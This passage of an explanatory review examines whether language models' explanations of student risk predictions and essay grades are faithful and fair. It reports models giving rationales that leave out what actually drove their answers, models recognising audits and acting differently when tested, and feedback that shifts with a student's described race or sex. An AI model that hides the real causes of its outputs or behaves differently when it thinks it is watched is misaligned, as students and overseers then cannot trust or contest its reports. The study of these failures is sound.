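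Models also misreport whether an input raised or lowered a prediction when the effect runs against common sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by reversing the SHAP values in the prompt so that, for example, scoring goals appeared to reduce a football team's chance of an award. A correct report would have repeated the reversed directions, but between 15% and 31% of the stated directions, depending on the model, matched the original values instead. With ordinary prompts, the same models got at most 4% of directions wrong. In the student data, the models most often made this error with past class failures, which the reversed values showed as helping a student pass.

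This correction can misreport real predictive models, which also contain counterintuitive effects. In one case that He and Martens describe, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as lowering that chance. Jonas's help-desk visits, which added 16 points to his risk, are a similar case. A language model may well describe them as a sign of commitment that worked in his favour, and his parents would have no reason to doubt it.

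### Which students get worse explanations?

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* aimed mainly to find out whether narratives treat groups of people differently. The researchers had each language model write about the same people from prompts that disclosed their protected attributes, withheld them, or swapped one for a false value, such as "male" for a girl. The rest of each profile stayed the same. If a difference between girls and boys disappears when the prompt withholds their sex, the label caused it. If the difference remains, it comes from other facts in their records.

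After correcting for the large number of comparisons, the researchers found 59 significant differences: 19 in accuracy, 34 in what the narratives mentioned and 6 in tone.

The differences in accuracy came mainly from students' records. Students in poor health, which the study defines as rating their own health fair or worse, received more reversed reasons. When the prompt left out health, Mistral Large gave 83% of directions correctly for them and 92% for students in good health. The figures for Ministral were 56% and 75%. Among students in poor health, 44% had three top inputs that all favoured passing, as Marta did, compared with 25% of those in good health, so the models had more opportunities to present these students' strengths as faults. Both results were only just statistically significant, and they rest on 43 students in poor health and 57 in good health.

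The employee data contain a stronger example. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reported that it counted against the employee in 37 of 39 cases. The error occurred for both sexes but affected more women, because more women than men had that much experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly reported whether the most important input counted for or against the employee in only 37% of women's cases, compared with 70% of men's.

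In other cases, the label itself changed the text. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its narratives about students in poor health and 2% of those about students in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the researchers had told it in the prompt that the predictive model did not use health. When they relabelled the students in good health as having bad health, mentions rose from 2% to 44%. A student told in a letter that health affected the outcome would wrongly believe that the school had held an illness against them, which could be unlawful discrimination if it were true.

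Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most faithful model on directions, but in the law data it often added a notice that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The notice appeared in 38% of its narratives for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. For Hispanic applicants, it appeared in 60%. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the 38% rate fell to 10%.

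The prompt does not fully support a notice of this kind, because a model that does not receive an applicant's race can still receive other inputs related to it. The notice also takes up space in a narrative limited to 250 words, and narratives that contained it covered fewer of the applicant's other circumstances. Besides the three main inputs, each law applicant had three more that a narrative could mention. Across the 50 non-white applicants, Claude's narratives mentioned 42 of these 150 additional inputs when the prompt left out race and 22 when the prompt included it.

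The differences in tone were smaller. The researchers counted positive and negative words and divided the difference between the two counts by their sum, which gives a score between −1 and 1. GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys, their average dropped to 0.36, so the word "male" was enough to produce the gap. In a letter with 28 such words, changing one positive word to a negative one lowers the score by about 0.07. The word list was designed for product reviews, and nobody has tested whether students would notice the difference. The result means little for any one letter, but a school that sends thousands might still not want boys' letters to be less positive on average.

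Some of these differences disappear with a stronger model and others when the prompt withholds the protected attribute:

| Difference | Gone with a stronger model? | Gone when the attribute is withheld? |
|---|---|---|
| More reversed reasons for students in poor health | Yes: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant difference | No |
| False claims that poor health affected the result | Yes: these two models did not make them | Yes |
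| More non-discrimination notices, and less explanation, for non-white law applicants | No: Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced this difference | Yes |
| Less positive tone for boys | No: GPT-4.1 produced this difference | Yes |

Only the two most expensive models showed no significant difference between groups in any of the four datasets, and only when the attributes were withheld. With about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. Withholding the attributes can even make a weaker model less accurate for one group. In the employee data, it reduced GPT-4o mini's value accuracy for women from 96% to 84%, because the model more often replaced an employee's real answer with the most common answer among employees who had done well. Even when applicants' race was withheld, Ministral was far more likely to mention the law school entrance test as a secondary factor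 for non-white applicants than for white ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

Van den Bulck and colleagues argue that differences between narratives can be legitimate when they come from the applicants' own records, but generally are not when they come only from a label. For example, language models tended to mention an applicant's university grades when these were good, and more of the women had good grades, so more of the women's narratives included grades.

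### Can software catch the errors?

An extractor that can find errors in a narrative could also help correct them before anyone reads it. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this type. One language model writes the narrative and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and length. If the grade is too low, the reader sees the original chart instead. At first the grader regularly missed a wrong direction if the values were right, so the researchers had to add an explicit instruction to check for this.

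He and Martens also had the narratives rewritten. An extractor processes the narrative, a program compares the result with the SHAP table, and the language model revises the narrative using a list of the errors. One narrative about a student gave the frequency of going out as 5 instead of 4, claimed that weekend drinking had improved rather than reduced the student's chance of passing, and swapped the importance of going out and past failures. The program found all three errors.

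With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, two rounds of rewriting reduced the number of faulty narratives from 30 out of 100 to 3. On the student data, the number fell from 8 out of 20 to 1. Most models improved little with further rounds.

The remaining errors had two main causes. Sometimes the feedback was too vague, for example when it flagged a wrong value without giving the right one. More often, the extractor misread a narrative that was arguably correct. If one factor "slightly" improved the odds and another gave a "minor" boost, it is hard for anyone to tell which mattered more. He and Martens tried having five language models read each narrative and vote. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this left one faulty narrative out of 100, but it did not help DeepSeek, the best extractor, because weaker models could outvote it.

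In another version, a further language model suggested ways to make the text flow better. Its suggestions undid most of the gains, leaving 28 or 25 faulty narratives out of 100, depending on the design. It recommended grouping the favourable factors together, which changed their order of importance, and sometimes recommended reversing the direction of a factor's effect to fit common sense.

All these results are weakened by the use of the same extractor to find the errors and to count how many remain. If it overlooks a reversed reason, the narrative goes uncorrected and is counted as faithful. He and Martens set this possibility aside because of an earlier test, in which the extractor flagged all 60 narratives that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had deliberately spoiled and only 1 of 53 correct ones. But they had spoiled them by shuffling the SHAP values among the inputs, which usually produces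 several errors at once, and the extractor had to notice only one to flag a narrative. A single reversed reason in an otherwise accurate and sensible letter is a harder and more realistic test.

These checkers also don't cover the explanations that a language model adds from its general knowledge, such as the gaps in algebra. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable additions by measuring how improbable each one was according to another language model. The measure rose for 42 of 47 isolated sentences that they had altered by hand, but the method failed on the narratives from reversed SHAP values, probably because the models had made their additions sound plausible. Even a perfect version would only pick out statements that sound odd, so it would miss a plausible claim like the one about Jonas's algebra.

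### Fixed sentences with blanks

A school could avoid most of these errors by using a template for this step instead of a language model. A template is a set of fixed sentences with blanks that a simple program fills in from the SHAP table. Jonas's letter might read: "The model estimated your risk of failing at 54%. The school places students at 50% or above in the remedial class. The average estimate is 20%. Your midterm mark of 48 raised yours by 24 points. Your 6 visits to the help desk raised it by 16 points. Your homework rate of 90% lowered it by 6 points."

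The program chooses "raised" or "lowered" by whether the number is positive or negative, so expectations about help desks cannot affect the choice. It cannot mention a student's health unless someone has written a sentence about health. For Marta, it would print three sentences containing "lowered", followed by the threshold, without special instructions. The school can also review every sentence before sending any letters. The template's sentences will still be wrong if the numbers it receives are wrong.

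The drawback of templates is how the letter reads. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, accept that templates are easier to control but call the results unnatural and rigid. They argue that people understand a connected story better than a list, and that a good narrative should spell out causes and effects. One of their scores rises when an explanation uses phrases such as "as a result" and "due to".

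A score that counts causal phrases does not measure whether the causes are real. The paper's own example explains a credit decision as a sequence in which the model "starts by looking at" the size of the loan, the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back, and further facts build on that shift. SHAP contains no such sequence, because it averages over every order in which the inputs could be added.

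Some evidence suggests that rewriting can make an explanation less informative. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, studied language models that answered questions about short passages. For each answer, an attribution method identified the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the model. The explanation either quoted this sentence in a template or used GPT-4o mini's rewording of the same evidence. Another language model then used the explanation to predict the first model's answer to a different question about the passage. The template explanations raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the reworded ones by only about 2.

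This result may not carry over to students' letters. The reader was a language model, and the rewriter, which had to produce one concise sentence, may have cut useful details that the template quoted in full. Templates also had no advantage when they named single words instead of whole sentences, which suggests that the explanation's content mattered more than its form. Still, the experiment shows that fluent rewording can add nothing useful.

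In surveys, readers tend to prefer narratives, and a letter made of six similar sentences is dull. A template with 25 inputs, many of them database codes, also needs someone to write a clear sentence for each one. A compromise is to let a language model choose from approved phrases, as the system for advanced mathematics recommendations in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* does.

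## When a language model gives the grade, do its reasons show what produced it?

A template works for Jonas's letter because SHAP produces the list of contributions before anyone writes the letter. When a language model marks an essay itself, there is usually no such list to copy. The school has a mark and a rationale, both from the same model.

### How a mark gets its reasons

Suppose Jonas writes a history essay on the causes of the First World War, and his school has a language model mark it out of six. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and "4" has the highest. It writes "4" and then continues from that grade: "You explain the alliance system well, but your conclusion is thin."

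The model produced the "4" through a very large calculation over the whole essay. It then produced the comment through further calculations, which had the "4" as part of their input. The comment therefore fits both the essay and the mark, and almost any essay contains something that fits a given mark. If the school had typed in a "3" itself, the model would probably have generated a justification for that too. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about how that process works.

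A school can ask the model to give its reasons before the mark. The reasons are then part of the model's input when it produces the mark, so they can affect it. But the essay is still part of the input, and its length or vocabulary can affect the mark without appearing in the reasons. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, so a school has to test the exact prompt it uses.

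### Testing a reason

Researchers test a rationale by changing the input and having the model mark it again. In the simplest version, the deletion test, they remove a passage that the rationale cites. If Jonas's essay still gets a 4 without the paragraph on alliances that the rationale praised, that paragraph probably did not earn him the mark. However, he may have made the same point elsewhere, and either passage might have been enough. Deleting a paragraph can also lower the mark simply by leaving a gap in the essay, so careful evaluators also delete random passages of similar length for comparison.

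A concept-change test changes one feature of a text while keeping the text natural. For example, the evaluator might rewrite Jonas's essay in simpler words but keep the same argument. If the mark drops to 3 and neither rationale mentions vocabulary, the rationales have left out something that affected the mark.

In a planted-cue test, the evaluator adds a detail that should not affect the mark, such as a note that another examiner gave the essay a 5. If the model then raises its mark to 5 but gives the quality of the essay's argument as the reason, its rationale has left out the real cause.

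### Reasons that change sides

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a clear example of a concept change. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else. The model now chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex. In one explanation from the first version, the model favoured the younger applicant for her problem-solving skills, and in one from the second, it favoured the older applicant for her experience. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version.

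For each concept in a question, the researchers measured how much changing it altered the model's answers and how often the explanations cited it as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effect, and around 0 if there is no relationship. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

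| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Each task had only 30 questions, so the uncertainty ranges in brackets overlap too much to rank the three models. But all three scored low on the medical task, which is closer to marking because the model has to weigh several pieces of evidence. In one question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

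The evidence from planted cues is less clear. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models from 2023 and 2024 by having them judge which of two summaries was better. In most experiments the summaries were paraphrases of each other, and the researchers varied only the labels saying what kind of software had written them. False labels hardly moved the verdicts towards the summary the labels favoured, but the explanations changed even when the verdict did not. It is hard to tell how much they changed. On the scale used, identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts should score about 0.5, so the reported average of 0.75 to 0.81 is implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict. It is also unclear whether the explanations leaned towards the labels, since even in the model with the strongest leaning, only about 43% of explanations were closer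 to the description of the favoured label than to the other description.

When the researchers revealed the correct labels after a verdict, the models changed the verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries had not changed. This fell to between 5% and 22% when the models had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score from those notes without changing them. A school could use this procedure to grade essays. It would make the reasons more likely to affect the grade, but would not guarantee it, because the published prompt also contains the full texts and the model is only instructed to score from its notes.

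Newer "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer, but Tapwal and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and colleagues in which this working often left out hints that had clearly influenced the models' answers.

### Ten sentences from a mathematics lesson

*From Scoring to Explanations*, published in July 2026 by Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, applies deletion to a real rating scale. The researchers used transcripts of American elementary mathematics lessons, divided into 6,005 segments of about 15 minutes. An expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback to pupils. A segment gets a high rating if the teacher asks probing questions and builds on pupils' answers, and a low one if feedback is poor or absent.

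Seventeen language models rated 1,230 of the segments. Eight were small models such as BERT, which do not write text. The researchers trained these on the other 4,775 segments to output a rating. The other nine were open models that do write text, released between December 2023 and April 2025. They received instructions and one example for each of the seven ratings.

For the small trained models, SHAP calculated how much each sentence contributed to the rating, and the researchers took the ten with the largest effects. The text-writing models received a rating and the transcript with numbered sentences, and had to list the ten sentences that had most influenced the rating. The researchers then deleted the ten sentences one at a time and had the same model rate the segment again after each deletion.

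The table shows the six models the researchers examined most closely. The spread is the standard deviation of a model's ratings. A positive change means the rating fell after ten deletions, and a negative change means it rose.

| Model | Who chose the sentences | Mean error | Spread | Change, chosen sentences | Change, random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
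| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model | 1.67 | 1.13 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model | 1.63 | 1.60 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The model | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanations are substantially more faithful than the language models'. The table only partly supports this. Ten deletions moved every model's rating by less than half a point on average. The largest change came from Qwen3 235B's own choices, which moved its rating more than SHAP's choices moved any trained model's. Across all 17 models, the average change was 0.18 points for SHAP and 0.17 for the language models' lists.

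The comparison looks better for SHAP when each change is measured against the spread of that model's ratings. BERT large rates nearly every segment close to 4, so a change of 0.33 is about 80% of its spread. Qwen3 235B's ratings cover most of the scale, so its change of 0.39 is only about a third of its spread.

The narrow spread is a problem, though. Someone who ignored the transcripts and gave every segment the same middling rating would have had a mean error of 0.96. The best of the trained models did no better, and the language models did worse. Because the software barely recognises good feedback, even a perfectly faithful explanation of its rating may reveal little about how it does so.

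SHAP and the language models also chose very different sentences. On average, 8.5% of all the different sentences on the two lists appeared on both. For two lists of ten, that is one or two shared sentences. Two random lists of ten from a segment of 100 sentences would share one on average. But SHAP's lists describe the trained models, and two models can rely on different sentences, so the low overlap doesn't show that either list is wrong about its own model.

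The researchers therefore also tested SHAP's lists on the language models. Deleting the sentences on those lists changed Qwen3 235B's rating by 1.3 to 1.4 points, more than three times as much as deleting the sentences the model itself had listed. This is the study's best evidence that a language model's list left out what mattered to its rating. But most of the change came with the first deletion, and all three SHAP lists had nearly the same effect, even though deleting the sentences on DeBERTaV3 large's list had hardly changed that model's own rating. Something other than the sentences themselves, such as a difference in how the researchers prepared the transcripts, may have caused this pattern. With Llama 3.1 8B, two of the SHAP lists changed the rating less than the model's own list did, and the third raised it by more than half a point.

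The averages may also hide real effects. Some sentences raise a rating and others lower it, so a list that correctly identified both could produce an average change near zero.

The experiment also differs from what a school would do. The prompt attributed the rating to an expert even when the model had given it, so the models were asked to justify an expert's rating rather than explain their own. They also returned only sentence numbers, so the experiment didn't test the further claims that a written rationale makes, such as that the teacher's questions were shallow. The study gives a school good reason to test a list of supposedly decisive sentences before showing it to anyone, but it doesn't establish that SHAP would produce a better list.

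### Does the model have a separate mark for grammar?

Rationales for essay marks often discuss criteria such as grammar, vocabulary and relevance one by one, which implies that the model judges each separately. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for these separate judgements in the numbers a model computes between receiving an essay and producing a mark.

They took 26 good answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English and had another language model weaken each answer on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters confirmed which criterion was weaker in each version. The researchers then compared a marking model's activity on the good and weakened versions to get a pattern for each criterion. Finally, they added a pattern to the model's activity while it marked a weakened answer, and measured how far the mark rose.

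If grammar affected the mark separately from other criteria, the grammar pattern should restore the mark of an answer with bad grammar much better than the vocabulary pattern does. But the matching pattern did better than a wrong one by only 0.0074 points on average, less than 2% of the total effect. For the longer tasks the patterns were partly distinct, so the models contained some information about separate criteria, but the patterns mainly raised the mark regardless of which criterion was weak. The pattern for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect, and the one for relevance of argument had no detectable effect.

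Suppose Jonas reads in the rationale that he lost a mark for weak grammar. In a model like these, his grammar errors may have lowered a general estimate of quality, which then lowered his score on every criterion. Fixing his grammar might still help, but the rationale's division of the grade into criteria would be partly made up.

The 25 models in the study are very different from those schools use. The largest had about 10 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions. Their marks agreed only modestly with human ones, though the result was the same for the seven that agreed best. *AI as Essay Grader*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, provides related evidence from more familiar models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave an essay very similar scores on every criterion, while OpenAI's later o1 distinguished between criteria more, as human raters do. Newer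 models may therefore have less of this problem.

### Do models give the reasons a human would?

Another way to judge a rationale is to compare it with a human marker's. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) does this for emails that 30 American college students wrote in Chinese. Seven models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, marked the emails from 0 to 6 and gave reasons, and software measured how similar those reasons were to a certified human rater's.

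For six of the seven models, the model's reasons were on average more similar to the rater's when their marks differed by one point than when they matched, though for one of the six this rests on a single email. This contradicts the researchers' statement that the reasons were consistently more similar when the marks agreed. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater on marks, but its reasons were among the less similar ones. OpenAI's o1 agreed less well on marks, but its reasons were the most similar when the marks matched. So in this small sample, similarity to the rater's reasons was a poor guide to agreement on marks.

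The similarity measure also ignored any Chinese that a rationale quoted from a student's email, because the researchers removed all non-English characters before comparing the texts. This is a serious gap, since a student would most want to check specific quotations. Even a perfect match with a human rater's reasons would show only that the model's reasons were plausible, because the human's reasons describe, at best, how the human reached a mark.

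In a study led by the University of Cambridge, AI-written comments on essays were three to eight times as long as human ones, so the researchers shortened them to match. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports for China's Science and Technology Daily that staff and students then could not tell which comments came from AI. Yet the same models agreed with human examiners on the class of the essay only about half the time.

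### How accurate are the marks?

That study, described in ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment*, is useful because it used recent models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They marked 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three universities. The AI and the human examiners chose the same degree band for 35% to 63% of essays, depending on the university. The researchers had given the models full marking criteria and the expected distribution of marks, and had made them explain their judgement on each criterion before marking. Asking for reasons first therefore did not make the models' marks reliably match the examiners'.

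The models tended to give middling marks. They marked the best essays too low and the weakest too high, so they were least accurate where the result matters most to a student. Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks 'homogenised' university marking, Cambridge study warns* quotes the researchers' finding that all the systems were "oversensitive to linguistic features". Longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences got higher marks. Good essays may be longer, but human examiners were less affected by these features. If length helps raise a mark, a rationale that praises only the argument is incomplete. A university could check for this by padding some essays without adding content.

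Other research also found that AI marks often differ from human ones. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, published in August 2026, compared two versions of ChatGPT with human markers on 50 bioscience essays. The overall marks were often broadly similar, but marks for individual essays and for the seven separate criteria differed greatly. ChatGPT generally gave higher marks than the humans and spread them less widely. A student who used it to check a draft could easily expect a better result than an examiner would give.

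*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from earlier studies of automated scoring of schoolchildren's short answers, all on the same ten questions. Models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT models, agreed less with human markers than BERT-type models did, which process an answer as a whole. Agreement was also lower on reading questions than on science questions. How closely human markers agreed with one another on a question did not predict how well the models would do on it. Hardy warns that only the direction of these effects is reliable, not their size. The paper's prompted models go up to GPT-4.1, so some results are out of date, but the finding about human markers still means that schools cannot assume a question is safe to automate just because teachers find it easy to mark.

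### Should a rationale be faithful or useful?

Some researchers doubt that the usual tests of faithfulness suit language models at all, and Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed mark may be due to chance. Small changes in spacing or punctuation can also alter an answer, so when an evaluator removes content, the mark may change because of the editing rather than the missing content. The gaps make the text unnatural, which may cause odd behaviour such as a refusal. A model can also answer from its general knowledge when the relevant text is gone.

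Most of these objections are reasons to run the tests more carefully. An evaluator can repeat each prompt many times, as Matton and colleagues did, and compare deletions with random ones, as Bueno and colleagues did. Replacing a passage with a natural alternative avoids leaving gaps in the text. The University of Cambridge reports that the AI systems in its study gave an essay the same or a similar mark each time, so chance may also be a smaller problem with recent models. On the objection about general knowledge, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves concede that if an explanation cites a passage and removing it changes nothing, this can count as evidence against the explanation.

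Their alternative is to judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A model might set out the evidence for and against a mark and leave the decision to a teacher. They present this as a complement to faithfulness and accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But their argument can be made more strongly for essays. No one can check Jonas's predicted risk of failing when the prediction is made, but a teacher can check a grade by reading the essay. If the rationale gives good reasons for a 4, and a teacher who reads the essay agrees, then the essay deserves a 4, and it hardly matters what went on inside the model.

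For one essay and an attentive teacher, this is largely right. It is also enough for comments on a draft, where Jonas needs good advice and no decision depends on the mark. It fails when the same hidden influence affects many essays. If a model gives padded essays an extra half mark, each rationale can still offer respectable reasons for a mark a teacher would accept. Jonas's short essay got a 4 when an equally good long one got a 5, and neither he nor any single teacher would notice.

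Bueno and colleagues are stricter, arguing that people need to understand how and why a model reached a score to challenge it, and that systems should not present untested rationales as authoritative. This is the better rule for grades that count. A student who appeals on the basis of the stated reasons will waste the appeal if something else produced the mark, just as Jonas would if his placement letter wrongly gave algebra as the reason.

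### Human markers rationalise too

Teachers also form a quick impression of an essay and find reasons for it afterwards. Research on marking documents a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the separate marks for grammar, organisation and so on. Huang and colleagues point out that the shared control they found may reproduce this human habit. If teachers' reasons are also unreliable, it may seem unfair to demand better ones from a model.

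Daisy Christodoulou, who works for the British marking company No More Marking, raised this possibility in a 2020 book. In *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), she and the company's chief executive report that their AI judges agree with human judges about which of two pieces of writing is better 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 85% for two humans. They take this as a sign that the AI values the same things people do. They sell the service, so they have an interest in the result. Choosing the better of two texts is also easier than placing an essay in the right band, since guessing would be right half the time. But the agreement is close to the human level, and many of the largest disagreements turned out to be human slips, such as pressing the wrong button.

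Agreement on results reveals little about the reasons behind them. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that an AI that measured only length could be highly consistent. They haven't found a way to trick their AI judges into giving undeserved top marks. This is somewhat reassuring, but they run the system, and a search by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

A teacher's comment shouldn't be treated as a record of the teacher's thinking either, and the comparison with humans is fair to that extent. But schools should still test a model, because models are much easier to test than teachers. In an afternoon, a school can have a model mark the same essay 100 times with one paragraph changed. Nobody can ask that of a teacher, who would also remember the essay after the first reading.

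Errors also spread differently among human markers and AI models. A teacher who favours long words affects their own classes, and a second marker may not share that bias. The University of Cambridge found that the AI models' marks were much closer to one another than to human marks. If a university used a second model to check the first, both could therefore reward the same long words and produce matching marks, each with a sensible rationale. The university could then mistake the match for independent confirmation.

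## Do feedback and reasons change with what the model is told about the student?

So far, the model marking Jonas's essay has had only the essay. A school's software may also pass on facts about him, such as his first language, a learning disability or last year's grades. When researchers swapped a student's sex or race in the prompt, narratives about risk predictions sometimes changed, although the prediction stayed the same. Comments on students' work can change in the same way. If some students get vaguer comments with their grades, they will find it harder to learn why they lost marks, or to dispute the grade.

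### One essay, two descriptions

Suppose the school sends Jonas's history essay to a model twice, describing the writer once as a native speaker of English and once as someone still learning it. In this identical-essay design, only the description of the writer changes, and the researcher compares the model's responses. Comparing the feedback given to real native speakers and real learners would not isolate the effect of the description, because their essays differ too.

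One pair of responses is weak evidence, because a model's wording varies from run to run. Researchers use hundreds of essays and look for differences that recur. Ideally, they also send some prompts twice to measure how much the feedback varies by chance.

The design measures the effect of a description of the student, but schools don't always supply one. The model's input may instead include a name, a record from the school's learning platform or an essay written in a dialect. The design also can't show whether a difference is good or bad for the student. An English learner may benefit from a comment on verb tenses that a native speaker doesn't need.

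A model may also detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. But the models nearly always recognised a transparent audit, and they treated otherwise identical applications as tied whether they differed in race or in a hobby. A model that passes such a test could still treat real students unequally, because no two real essays are identical.

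### Six hundred essays by eighth-graders

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) applied the design to 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). Half the essays were about whether a school should require community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. Four language models commented on the essays: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two of Meta's Llama models. According to Education Week (2026), classroom tools are commonly built on models like these, but the study did not include the newest models.

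The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on passages of the essay in the way that best addressed the student's needs. Other versions added one sentence about the student.

| The student... | Compared with a student who... |
|---|---|
| does not meet academic standards in the class | exceeds them |
| has an English language learner designation | has no description |
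| has a learning disability designation | has no description |
| is Black, Hispanic or Asian | is White |
| is female | is male |
| is unmotivated to succeed in the class | is motivated |

The researchers then looked for words that were more common in one set of feedback than in the other. If "spelling" makes up 20 of every 1,000 words in the feedback for English learners and 10 of every 1,000 in the rest, its odds are about twice as high in the first set, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 0.7. The method divides this logarithm by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get a z-score. The standard error might be 0.1 for a common word, which gives a z-score of 7, and 0.5 for a rare word, which gives a z-score of 1.4 and means the difference could easily be chance. The researchers kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96.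 They removed words about the essay topics, took the 20 strongest words that were significant for more than one model, and read comments containing them.

The table shows some of these words for six of the descriptions. The last column gives the share of the feedback made up of the 20 words that were more common with that description, first without any description in the prompt and then with that one.

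| Description | More common | Less common | Share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, vocabulary, verb, tense | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Learning disability | great, let's, simpler, shorter | reasoning, analysis, argument | 3.3% → 6.6% |
| Black | great, powerful, experience, our | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic | English, vocabulary, cultural, family | evidence, argument, counterargument | 1.7% → 3.7% |
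| Asian | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, counterargument, unclear | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Female | love, wonderful, feel, empathy | specific, explain, support, data | 6.1% → 6.7% |

Some comments were crude. GPT-3.5 Turbo told a student described as a girl that community service could benefit "girls like us". GPT-4o advised a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Others would look harmless on their own, such as "Your personal story is powerful!" for a student described as Black. Students described as White more often received advice to avoid the first person and add evidence.

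Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism. The word lists support this, but the researchers did not count the substantive criticisms each essay received, so it is unclear how much useful advice a student would lose. The last column of the table also somewhat overstates the effect, because the researchers picked the 20 words that were more common in feedback written with the description and then measured them in the same feedback, which guarantees some increase.

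The results for race and gender also depended on the essay topic. Only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for both topics, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation, although many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. Even describing a student as "White" slightly raised the share of words typical of feedback for Black students, apparently because mentioning any race makes a model more likely to write about identity.

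### Names, dialect and other hints

A school might respond by removing such descriptions from its prompts. Tan and colleagues tested part of this by telling the models only the student's first name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily. The models still used more of the words associated with the description "Black" when given names typical of Black students, but overall, names had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

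Names do not always matter less than explicit descriptions, however. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, had five language models tutor a simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used another language model to rate the tutoring and expressed group differences on a scale from 0 to 1, treating 0.10 as large enough to matter. Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to explicit descriptions, but its group difference reached 0.205 when names signalled both gender and ethnicity. GPT-5 mini responded less to names than to descriptions. Among the explicit descriptions, those of a student's first language or immigration background produced the largest differences. These figures average the size of the differences regardless of which group got the better tutoring, so chance differences do not cancel out, and some of the smaller figures may be mostly noise.

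The essay itself can also reveal the writer's background. *genai is racist period*, a 2024 post on Punya Mishra's blog, describes two versions of a seventh-grader's passage, one mentioning classical music and the other rap. All five models tested gave the classical version a higher average score, but the largest gap was 2.2 points out of 100. Dialect is harder to remove than a mention of music, and it would remain even if a school deleted every name and description of the student. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models all favoured Standard American English continuations, even after text in African American English.

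### "He", "she" and the Seagoing Cowboys

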